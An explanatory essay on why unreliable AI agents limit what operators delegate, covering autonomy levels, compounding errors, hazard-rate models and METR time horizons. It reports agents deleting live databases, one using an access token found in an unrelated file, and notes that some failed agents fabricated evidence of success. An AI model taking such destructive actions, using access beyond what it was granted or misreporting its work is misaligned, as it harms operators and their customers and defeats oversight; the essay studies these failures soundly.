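# How the unreliability of AI agents limits what operators delegate to them

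## What does it mean to hand a task over to an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings, for example by running commands on a computer, editing files, sending messages or placing orders. Companies, armed forces and criminal groups use agents, and each has to decide how much an agent may do while nobody is checking. An agent can be capable of a task and still fail at it too often, or too badly, to be left unsupervised. Forecasts of how AI will affect work, war or computer security can therefore go wrong if they are based only on what the best systems can do.

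Suppose a web shop's order page stops working because its new code expects a column that is missing from the live database, which holds real customers' orders. A developer asks an agent to fix the fault. The agent reads the error log, inspects the tables and proposes commands one at a time, and the developer reads and approves each command before it runs. The repair takes most of a morning, because the agent needs forty commands and the developer has other work. When the next fault occurs, the developer describes the problem, gives the agent the database password and leaves it to run commands without approval.

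The operator is the person or organisation that decides what an agent may do and bears the consequences. In this example, the operator is the shop, acting through its developer. Delegation, or handing over, means letting an agent act without a person approving each step, so the shop delegated only the second repair. Review means that a person or another system checks an agent's action or output before it takes effect. An operator can delegate a task and still have the agent's actions reviewed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such an arrangement for the company's coding agent. New sessions on individual and team plans no longer stop for the user's approval at every action, and an automated classifier blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible.

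*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses the word delegation more broadly, to include the transfer of responsibility and accountability along with authority. The shop transfers only authority to its agent. If the orders vanish, the shop still has to explain this to its customers.

Something close to the second repair happened in July 2026. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that a developer connected Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's live database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure on its own. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of that structure. The command needs a scratch database, which it wipes before use, and the agent gave it the address of the live one. This wiped all 22 tables, including users and reviews, though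 the developer could recover most of the contents from backups and other copies. Approving each command might not have prevented this, because the developer would have had to spot one wrong address in what looked like a harmless comparison.

### Degrees of autonomy

Engineers were ranking machines by how much they do unaided long before there were AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely; carmakers and regulators now use a similar scale for self-driving cars. For the database, four steps are enough:

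1. The agent suggests. It writes out a repair, and the developer decides whether to run it.
2. The agent acts after approval. It can run the commands itself, but each one waits for a yes.
3. The agent acts while a person can stop it. Commands run at once, and the developer watches and can interrupt.
4. The agent acts alone. The developer sees only the result.

Delegation begins at the third step of the scale. How far up an agent sits depends partly on how people set it up. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats this as a choice separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak one run unattended if its job is simple and narrow enough.

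In software, most practice seems to have settled on the third step. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes the usual arrangement as handing over a bounded task while staying close enough to interrupt. Usage data from late 2025 and early 2026 are consistent with this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users had changed how they supervised, approving less beforehand and stepping in more often midway. But the product then asked for approval by default, and some people were presumably just changing a setting they disliked, which may explain part of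 the rise in automatic approval.

The power to interrupt an agent is useful only if there is time to use it. In April 2026 an agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request to the hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder's account (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). At that speed, a developer watching the screen would have had little more chance of stopping it than one who was away. The agent was doing routine work in a test environment, hit a problem with a credential, and used an access token that it found in an unrelated file. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* adds that the company eventually got the data back, and that some of the details rest on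 the chatbot's own report.

An operator therefore rarely picks the same step for every action. The shop could let the agent read any table without approval, require approval for changes, and prohibit deletions. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) sets out further limits for access-control software to enforce: an agent may act only under stated conditions, only until a certain time, or only once several parties have agreed.

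Duration also matters, because no one will stay up overnight to approve a thousand steps. In Anthropic's sample of its customers' agents, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Reversibility matters as well. Tomašev and colleagues argue that deleting a database calls for much stricter limits than flagging an entry in it, which anyone can undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million. The estimate relies on Claude's classification of single actions, without the context of the longer runs they belonged to.

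### Capability and reliability

An agent's capability is what it can do at its best or on average, while its reliability is how consistently it succeeds under varied conditions and how predictable and limited in harm its failures are. A success rate mostly measures capability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails on particular tasks from one that fails just as often but at random.

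Suppose the shop has 1,000 database repairs to do in a year and can use either of two agents, each of which succeeds at 90% of them. The erratic agent has a one-in-ten chance of failing at any repair. The predictable agent fails at every repair that involves merging two tables, which is a tenth of the work, and succeeds at the rest. Each would botch about 100 repairs if the shop didn't intervene.

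Suppose the developer has time to review 100 repairs and catches every fault in the ones reviewed. With the predictable agent, the developer reviews the merges, and the other 900 repairs go through unsupervised without a failure. With the erratic agent, the developer can't tell which 100 to review. A random selection will contain about ten of the failures, and the other 90 will reach the live database. To let only about ten through, the developer would have to review 900 repairs, and the shop would have delegated very little.

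One measure that Rabanser and colleagues propose captures part of this difference. They run each task several times, take the success rate *p* for that task, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. The erratic agent has *p* = 0.9 on every task and scores 0.64. The predictable agent has *p* = 1 on most tasks and *p* = 0 on the merges; both values give 1, so it gets the maximum score of 1. The shop, however, needs failures it can recognise in advance, and the measure does not test for that. If the predictable agent always failed on the same tenth of repairs but those repairs had nothing visible in common, it would still score 1, and a developer with a new repair would again face a one-in-ten chance of failure.

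The erratic agent is better for some jobs. If a quick test shows whether a repair worked, and a failed attempt does no damage, the agent can try again. If each attempt fails one time in ten, three independent attempts would leave one repair in a thousand unsolved, whereas the predictable agent would fail at a merge however often it tried. The case for the predictable agent is strongest where a failure does harm before anyone notices it, as is often true of work on a live database.

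The severity of failures also matters. Two agents can have the same success rate at repairs, even if one fails with an error message and the other leaves a table missing. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds nine times in ten and fails unpredictably otherwise may be "a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system". They think coding assistants spread so widely despite their faults because a programmer was there to check the output before it took effect.

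### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The shop never observes an agent's reliability directly. The developer forms a belief about how the next repair will go from past repairs and perhaps the vendor's claims. Researchers who study people and machines call that belief or attitude "trust". Reliance is the developer's resulting behavior, and delegation is a strong form of it. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it.

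*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), a framework for American space agencies, adopts a definition of trustworthiness as a system's real competence, given its authority and the consequences of what it might do. By this definition, an AI agent can be trustworthy with a copy of a database but not with the original. An operator can therefore make the agent more trustworthy by removing its permission to delete data, without improving the agent itself.

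How much people rely on a system often doesn't match how much they trust it. Hobbs and colleagues cite evidence that people under a very heavy workload tend to rely on an automated assistant even if they don't trust it. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on the AI, which was easier to reach and spared them the embarrassment of asking a person. Heavy use of agents is therefore poor evidence that they are trustworthy, and the rise in automatic approval among Claude Code's experienced users does not by itself show that the agent had become more reliable.

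### Does unreliability limit delegation?

If operators respond to the harm that failures cause them, they should hand over fewer tasks to an agent that fails often, unpredictably or badly, let it run for shorter stretches, and withhold dangerous permissions from it. They should loosen these limits as agents become more reliable.

There is some evidence that unreliability limits what people delegate to AI agents. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI, though people who are concerned may still delegate. Anthropic's usage data measure behaviour more directly. In early January 2026, only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. Around that time, the evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five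 hours. Anthropic calls the difference a "deployment overhang", meaning that users allow models less autonomy than the models can handle, but it warns that the first figure measures how long the agent runs, while the second measures how difficult a task is for a person. Some of the overhang may be ordinary prudence, since a sensible operator would closely supervise a model that fails at half of its five-hour tasks.

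The claim could still fail if operators misjudge reliability. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people do grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images with a simulated AI whose accuracy the experimenters had fixed for each task. Participants could accept its answer or act independently. They chose based on how accurate they believed it was, but they updated those beliefs only about half as much as the evidence warranted. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. Someone who ended one task rating the AI ten points higher began the next with an expectation three or four points higher, although the accuracy there was different. A developer impressed by an agent's code might similarly give it access to a database too soon. This was a controlled simulation, and a company with its own data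 at stake may learn faster. But if the pattern holds, operators will delegate according to an agent's reputation, which may be better or worse than its reliability warrants.

Operators may also care little about failures. The website in Antipov's report was a personal project with backups, and its owner had to do an unplanned rebuild after losing every table. That is annoying, but a person might knowingly risk it for the convenience. An operator whose failures mainly harm other people has even less reason to wait for a reliable agent, and a criminal group may be in that position.

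Finally, operators may feel pressure to delegate regardless of what they think of the agent. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, assumes that organisations under pressure to produce will keep delegating more. Anthropic reports that by mid-2026 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. It also reports that one customer, Gusto, adopted automated review because approval fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely. The session figure does not show why people switched the checks off. Some may have felt rushed, and others may have judged, perhaps correctly, that the agent could not reach anything important.

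Well-known accidents have not ended the practice. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). The operator, SaaStr, counted 1,206 executives' records among the losses. PocketOS lost its database nine months later, and in October 2026 an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Nobody has published a count of the comparable jobs that agents finished without incident over the same period, or of the operators who read these stories and decided not to give an agent their password.

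## Why do small errors matter more as tasks get longer?

The agent that repaired the web shop's order page needed forty commands. Suppose it has a 99% chance of getting each command right, regardless of what happened before, and that a single wrong command ruins the repair because the agent never corrects its mistakes. The chance that all forty commands are right is 0.99 to the 40th power, or about 67%, so the agent would fail at about a third of repairs this long.

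In general, if an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.99, the success rate drops to 37% at 100 steps and to 2% at 400. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation round and ask how long a task can get before the success rate falls to a target *s*. If *p*ⁿ equals *s*, taking logarithms of both sides gives the horizon *H*, in steps:

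*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

For a target of 50%, an agent with *p* = 0.99 has a horizon of about 69 steps, and one with *p* = 0.999 has a horizon of about 693. The horizon depends as much on the target as on the agent. If the shop wants 99% of its repairs to succeed, the horizons drop to one step and ten steps.

When *p* is close to 1, ln(*p*) is almost exactly minus the error rate, so the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task an agent can complete. Improving per-step reliability from 98% to 99% takes the horizon from 34 steps to 69, while a ten-point improvement from 50% to 60% adds less than half a step.

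Sinha and colleagues argue that single-step accuracy can make AI progress look slower than it is. An agent with 50% step accuracy has a 50% chance of completing a one-step task. To have the same chance on tasks of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, it needs step accuracy of about 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Each gain in accuracy is smaller than the last even though the task length doubles each time, so someone who watched only step accuracy would think that progress was levelling off.

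All this assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and never repaired. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions for simplicity, but their own experiments contradict one of them.

### Do agents get worse as they go?

The experiments used a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers gave a language model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and reported the new running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

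All but the two smallest open models in the main test were almost perfect at the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce that result, but the model started well above 95%, so its accuracy was falling as the task went on.

A model's accuracy could fall over a long task because the text it has to read keeps getting longer, or because that text now contains its own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, although very large models showed almost no drop. The more errors the researchers planted, the worse the models did, and larger size did not prevent this.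 They call the effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a system trained to continue a text plausibly will tend to continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer, did not show the effect. At turn 100, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were about as accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. The researchers noticed that these models didn't refer back to their earlier answers in their working, which may explain the result.

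Reasoning also helped when the models had to add up many words in a single answer. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while DeepSeek-V3, answering without any working, could handle no more than six. If errors were independent, the step accuracies would be about 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.95% for Claude 4 Sonnet, so the two models would have scored almost the same on a test of single additions.

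However, adding up numbers is a narrow test. A wrong running total gives a model no sign that it has made a mistake, whereas a bad database command often produces an error message. The scoring also gave no credit for fixing a mistake later.

### From steps to hours

Real tasks do not divide into equal steps, so researchers often measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. METR usually reports the horizon at a 50% success rate because that is the easiest to estimate.

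Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, looked at METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and proposed a simple rule that fits them fairly well. It says that an agent has a constant hazard rate: given that it has not failed so far, its chance of failing in the next minute of the task is always the same. (These are minutes of human working time. The agent may need far fewer.) Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and an agent's 50% horizon, *T*₅₀, is then its half-life. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

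*P*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t* / *T*₅₀)

The same formula, *p*ⁿ, applies with time in place of steps. Doubling a task's length squares its success rate, so an agent may be able to do one day's work but not two. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The rule also converts the horizon at one success rate into the horizon at another. If *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the horizon at a success rate *q* is *T*₅₀ × ln(*q*) / ln(0.5), or about a third of *T*₅₀ at 80%, a seventh at 90%, a seventieth at 99% and a seven-hundredth at 99.9%. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a horizon of about 5.2 hours at 80%, 14 minutes at 99% and 1.4 minutes at 99.9%.

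METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from which the rule predicts an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes. METR estimated 15, which Ord considers close enough given the noise. The rule was less accurate for people who attempted the same tasks. About half succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at twelve hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at correcting early mistakes, or the figures may just mix people of different skill levels, with the more skilled accounting for a growing share of successes as tasks get longer.

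### Does the risk stay constant?

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard rate. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which statisticians use for lifetimes when the risk of failure changes with age. It adds one number, *k*, to the half-life formula:

*P*(*t*) = 0.5^((*t* / *T*₅₀)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is the same as before. If *k* is above 1, the hazard rises with time, as it does for a machine part that wears out. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton's estimates of *k* clustered around 0.6 for AI models, and the estimate for humans was about 0.37. Ord was persuaded because every model's estimate was below 1 by a statistically significant margin. A better fit alone would not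 have persuaded Ord, since a more flexible curve always fits at least as well as a simpler one.

If the hazard falls during a task, an agent with the same 50% horizon is more likely to complete very long tasks than it would be under a constant hazard, but less likely to complete short ones. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant hazard gives an agent a 0.1% chance of completing a 160-hour task, and a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 gives it about 6%. But the agent still fails half the time at 16 hours, so if the risk is lower late in a task, it must be higher early on. The 99% horizon is therefore 16 hours × (ln 0.99 / ln 0.5)^(1/0.6), or about 50 seconds, compared with 14 minutes under a constant hazard.

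In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Jacob Hilton questions whether agents fail at long tasks because there are more chances to slip. A long task is also more likely to contain one very hard part. Hilton's model assigns random numbers to the task and the agent, with more numbers for a longer task and more for an abler agent. The agent succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. Its chance of success is then *T*₅₀ / (*T*₅₀ + *t*), where *t* is the task's length and *T*₅₀ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

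Hilton checked this against METR's data by measuring how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. The theory predicts a slope of 1 for every AI model. The measured slopes ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, and most were a little below 1, as expected if the estimates of task length were noisy. Hilton considers both accounts incomplete, because a constant hazard leaves out recovery from small errors and the hardest-part account leaves out failures on the easier parts. Ord replied that a more natural model would require the agent to pass every part in turn, with a different chance of success at each, and that he had always expected some model to improve on his constant hazard.

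For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the three formulas give these horizons at other success rates:

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (*k* = 0.6) | Hardest part decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 1 second | 1 minute |

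They differ by a factor of about two at 80% reliability and by a factor of 17 at 99%. METR's own curve, a more flexible version of Hilton's, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull but gives 99% horizons about twenty times as long. Ord leans towards the Weibull but calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain". An operator that needs 99% reliability therefore can't convert a published 50% horizon into a 99% one. It would have to test the agent on its own short tasks. If errors are independent, it would need about 300 runs in a row without a failure to be fairly sure that the failure rate is below 1%.

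The measured hazard can also fall with task length even if agents don't become more reliable during a run. METR's figures show how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths, not when they go wrong within a run. Suppose that an agent has a 90% chance of surviving each hour on half of all tasks, and a 50% chance on the other half. Its hazard is constant on every task. Averaged over both kinds, it succeeds at 70% of one-hour tasks and 22% of eight-hour tasks, whereas the same constant hazard on all tasks, starting from 70%, would leave only 6% at eight hours. The hazard seems to fall because nearly all the eight-hour successes come from the easy kind. Ord raised this possibility in 2025. If it explains Hamilton's result, letting an agent run for longer doesn't make it safer, but an operator that can tell the two kinds of task apart could delegate the easy ones for much longer stretches.

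### Where errors enter long runs

For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In the first two fields, they had labels marking every step as right or wrong, which makes it possible to test directly whether errors are independent from one step to the next. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong step. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

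Errors on real tasks are far from independent and tend to come in bunches. The software figures imply that about one step in twenty is wrong overall. If those errors were scattered at random, only about 25% of runs of 28 steps, the average length in that field, would contain no errors. Because they bunch together, the share is about 43%. For a given number of errors, bunching leaves more runs free of errors but puts more errors in each of the others, on average.

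Rahman and colleagues say that one wrong step makes the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. That may overstate the effect of the error itself, because wrong steps will tend to cluster on hard tasks even if none of them causes the next. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting the errors themselves, but in their test the effect disappeared with reasoning models. Still, much of the clustering in real runs is probably causal, for a more ordinary reason than self-conditioning. An agent that has misunderstood the database will keep acting on that misunderstanding.

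*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository's folder failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong place. The first sign of the mistake came at step 23, when the command for saving the work returned an error because there was no repository there.

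The study covers 1,184 failed runs by seven models from 2025, all working through a command line. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, and the error that decided its outcome came at step 7. The median run could no longer be saved by about step 12 but showed no visible sign of trouble until about step 16. In 58% of the failures, the agent had ignored, forgotten or misread available information, most often by acting on an assumption it had not checked. Lack of knowledge or skill accounted for a third.

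*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) found a similar pattern in other systems. In the 95 failed runs it analysed, the fault typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence that contradicted the error appeared later, and in most of those no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, and the study did not have people check whether they agreed with it. However, in the runs that already had human labels, the step the model chose was within one step of the human label 59% of the time.

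Early errors fit a falling hazard, but they are weaker evidence for it than they look. A failed run often continues long after the decisive mistake, while the agent repairs the wrong thing or repeats itself. These extra steps make the mistake look earlier relative to the length of the run. Both studies also looked for the origins of failure only in failed runs, so they don't show how often an agent makes an early error and still succeeds.

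Other results don't fit a falling hazard. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks by adding subtasks and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success held steady or declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply past a certain length. With a constant or falling hazard, the biggest losses would come at the start. The length at which success dropped also varied a lot. Success on web tasks collapsed after very few additions, while success on database tasks lasted longer. These results may not really conflict with METR's, because the paper measures length in subtasks and METR measures it in human working time. Adding a subtask can also add a difficulty, as in Hilton's account.

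In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) conclude that independent compounding is "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". They think runs fall roughly into two groups, those that go fine and those that derail. Their main example is a simulated vending-machine business that agents had to manage over very long runs. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some in which it fell into a loop of confused behaviour and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to how full the model's working memory was. However, this conclusion depends on a handful of studies, and Rahman and colleagues found that about 43% of failed runs had no single turning point and went wrong gradually.

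An operator could manage a steady decline in reliability more easily, because it could work out how many commands an agent can be trusted with and stop it there. If runs either go well or derail early, a limit on length mostly cuts short runs that were going well, and the operator gains more by checking the agent's first few assumptions.

### What stops errors from adding up

The formula *p*ⁿ treats every error as final, but in practice agents recover from many of them. In the data of Zhao and colleagues, 71% of the successful runs contained at least one error that the agent overcame. Only the errors an agent fails to repair reduce its chance of success. With an error rate of 1% per step, the 50% horizon is 69 steps if the agent repairs none of its errors, about 85 if it repairs 19%, and about 250 if it repairs 72%.

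Those two percentages come from Rahman and colleagues, who measured something slightly different, namely how many runs succeeded after a first mistake. Computer-use agents solved 19% of the tasks on which they had made a mistake, compared with 72% for software engineering agents. The software agents recovered more often even though they were worse at noticing their mistakes. Other AI models judged from the agents' reasoning that they had missed the mistake in 76% of cases. They recovered because a failing test or an error message exposed the mistake, and a passing test confirmed the fix. The computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but got too little feedback to fix it.

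How long an agent can safely run therefore depends partly on its environment, which an operator can change. The web shop could write a test that places a dummy order after every change to the database. This wouldn't make the agent more accurate, but the shop would catch more of its errors while they were still easy to undo.

Feedback helps only if the agent uses it. Successful and failed runs in the command-line study received error signals about equally often, in 74% and 72% of cases. But agents responded to at least one signal in time in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Successful repairs took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent at some point fabricated evidence of success, usually after the run could no longer be saved, so an agent's own report that it has fixed a problem is poor evidence that it has.

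Operators can also use checkpoints, which are saved states that an agent can return to, so that an error doesn't force it to redo the whole task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 2% chance of finishing a 400-step task without an error. If the operator restarted from the beginning after each failure, the task would take about 56 attempts on average, or more than 22,000 steps. If the operator instead divided the task into ten stretches of 40 steps, tested the result after each, and returned to the last good state when a test failed, each stretch would succeed 67% of the time and need about 1.5 attempts on average. The whole task would then take about 600 steps.

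Checkpoints work so well in theory because the theory assumes that tests catch every error and that going back undoes all the damage. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 of the 95, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would probably have done the same thing again. A checkpoint also can't recall an email or reverse a payment. We can't tell from these runs how much that matters, because they took place in closed test environments and almost none touched an outside system.

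An operator can also have several copies of an agent attempt the whole task and pick the best attempt, as long as each works on its own copy of the data. Picking the best one is hard. When Rahman and colleagues showed failed runs to six leading AI models, the strongest model found the first mistake in fewer than a third of them. A small model trained for the purpose did better, and using it to choose among attempts raised the success rate on a set of command-line tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%.

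### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) reported a striking exception to the compounding of errors. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. A short computer program can solve it, but a language model writing out the moves in one go usually fails beyond five or six disks.

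The researchers divided the task as finely as possible, with each call to a language model producing a single move. The model received only the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, so a long history could not confuse it. It had to return the next move and the resulting position.

They then put every move to a vote. The system kept asking for fresh answers to the same step until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, and only then made the move. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), an answer that needs a lead of *k* votes to win is right with probability

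1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

The model errs here roughly once in a thousand answers. At that rate, a system that accepted the first answer to every step would have effectively no chance of completing a million steps. Requiring an answer to lead by two votes would raise the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three would raise it to 99.9%. Each additional vote in the lead cuts the error rate about a thousandfold, so the necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the cost of reliability rises slowly. The full run made no errors using GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that did not reason at length.

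Voting fails if the model gets the same step wrong every time. The researchers therefore discarded any answer that was very long or in the wrong format, on the theory that a long answer about a simple move is a sign of confusion. Very long answers were wrong about 10% of the time. Discarding the suspect answers barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

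Sinha and colleagues had earlier found that majority voting barely helped models keep running totals. The results likely differ because their voters all read the same growing history, including its mistakes, while Meyerson and colleagues gave each voter a clean start. Models in the Sinha study also did better when they saw only the last few turns.

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The steps are known in advance, and a few lines contain all the information needed for the next one. Because the researchers supplied the strategy, each step had a clear right answer, and they could measure the model's error rate on a sample before paying for the full run. Votes are easy to count because two answers either match exactly or don't. A wrong answer also does no harm until the system acts on it.

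Without the fine division, the method soon becomes too expensive. If each call has to produce many moves, correct answers still match one another but become rarer, and the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. Meyerson and colleagues also tried letting models divide up a problem themselves, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open which important tasks can be divided this way.

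Some steps in a database repair could be put to a vote among copies of the agent, such as choosing the address for a command. But most of the work is diagnosis, and nobody can list those steps beforehand. Two sound diagnoses may also be written quite differently, so something has to judge whether they agree. And if a configuration file labels the live database's address "test", every copy that reads the file may propose the same wrong address, so voting may not catch the error.

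## How reliable are today's agents?

METR's time horizons, the data that Ord and Hilton analysed, are also the best-known measure of what agents can do now. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how they are calculated. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt them and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times, and a program checks the results. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The time horizons are the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

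The people METR hires have about five years' experience on average, but they are new to the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. The developer who built the project might do the same task much faster.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
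|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
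| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

An operator that wants an 80% success rate has to keep to tasks four to ten times shorter than those agents complete half the time. Of the three formulas for how success falls with task length, the falling-hazard curve best matches this gap for five of the six models. It also gives the shortest task lengths at 99% success, so if it is right, cautious operators would have to delegate shorter tasks than the other two formulas suggest. The uncertainty intervals are too wide to show which formula is right.

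The models' ranking also depends on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's horizon at 50% but a shorter one at 80%. The intervals overlap, so neither lead is certain, but an operator choosing an agent for unsupervised work would be unwise to rely on the 50% figure alone.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. If a bug made two tasks in a hundred impossible, a perfect agent would succeed on only 98% of tasks and would have no 99% horizon.

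The failures behind these figures are only partly random. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts at about a third of the tasks, failed in all six at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This puts it between the predictable agent and the erratic one in the web shop example. It may be closer to the erratic one than these results suggest, because an agent with a 90% chance of success on a task still has a 53% chance of succeeding six times in a row.

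### Where METR's tasks run out

Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that its measurements above that length are unreliable. It last added a model to its table in May 2026. As of 20 November, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which lists its separate reports on individual models, showed none for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

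The only estimates for the strongest public models of late 2026 are extrapolations. According to Metavert, METR's current fit has the 50% horizon doubling about every 129 days, and METR says the trend at 80% is very similar. If the best models' 80% horizon grew at that pace from Claude Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in April, it would have reached about 11 hours by early December. The uncertainty in the April figure alone would put that figure anywhere from 6 to 24 hours.

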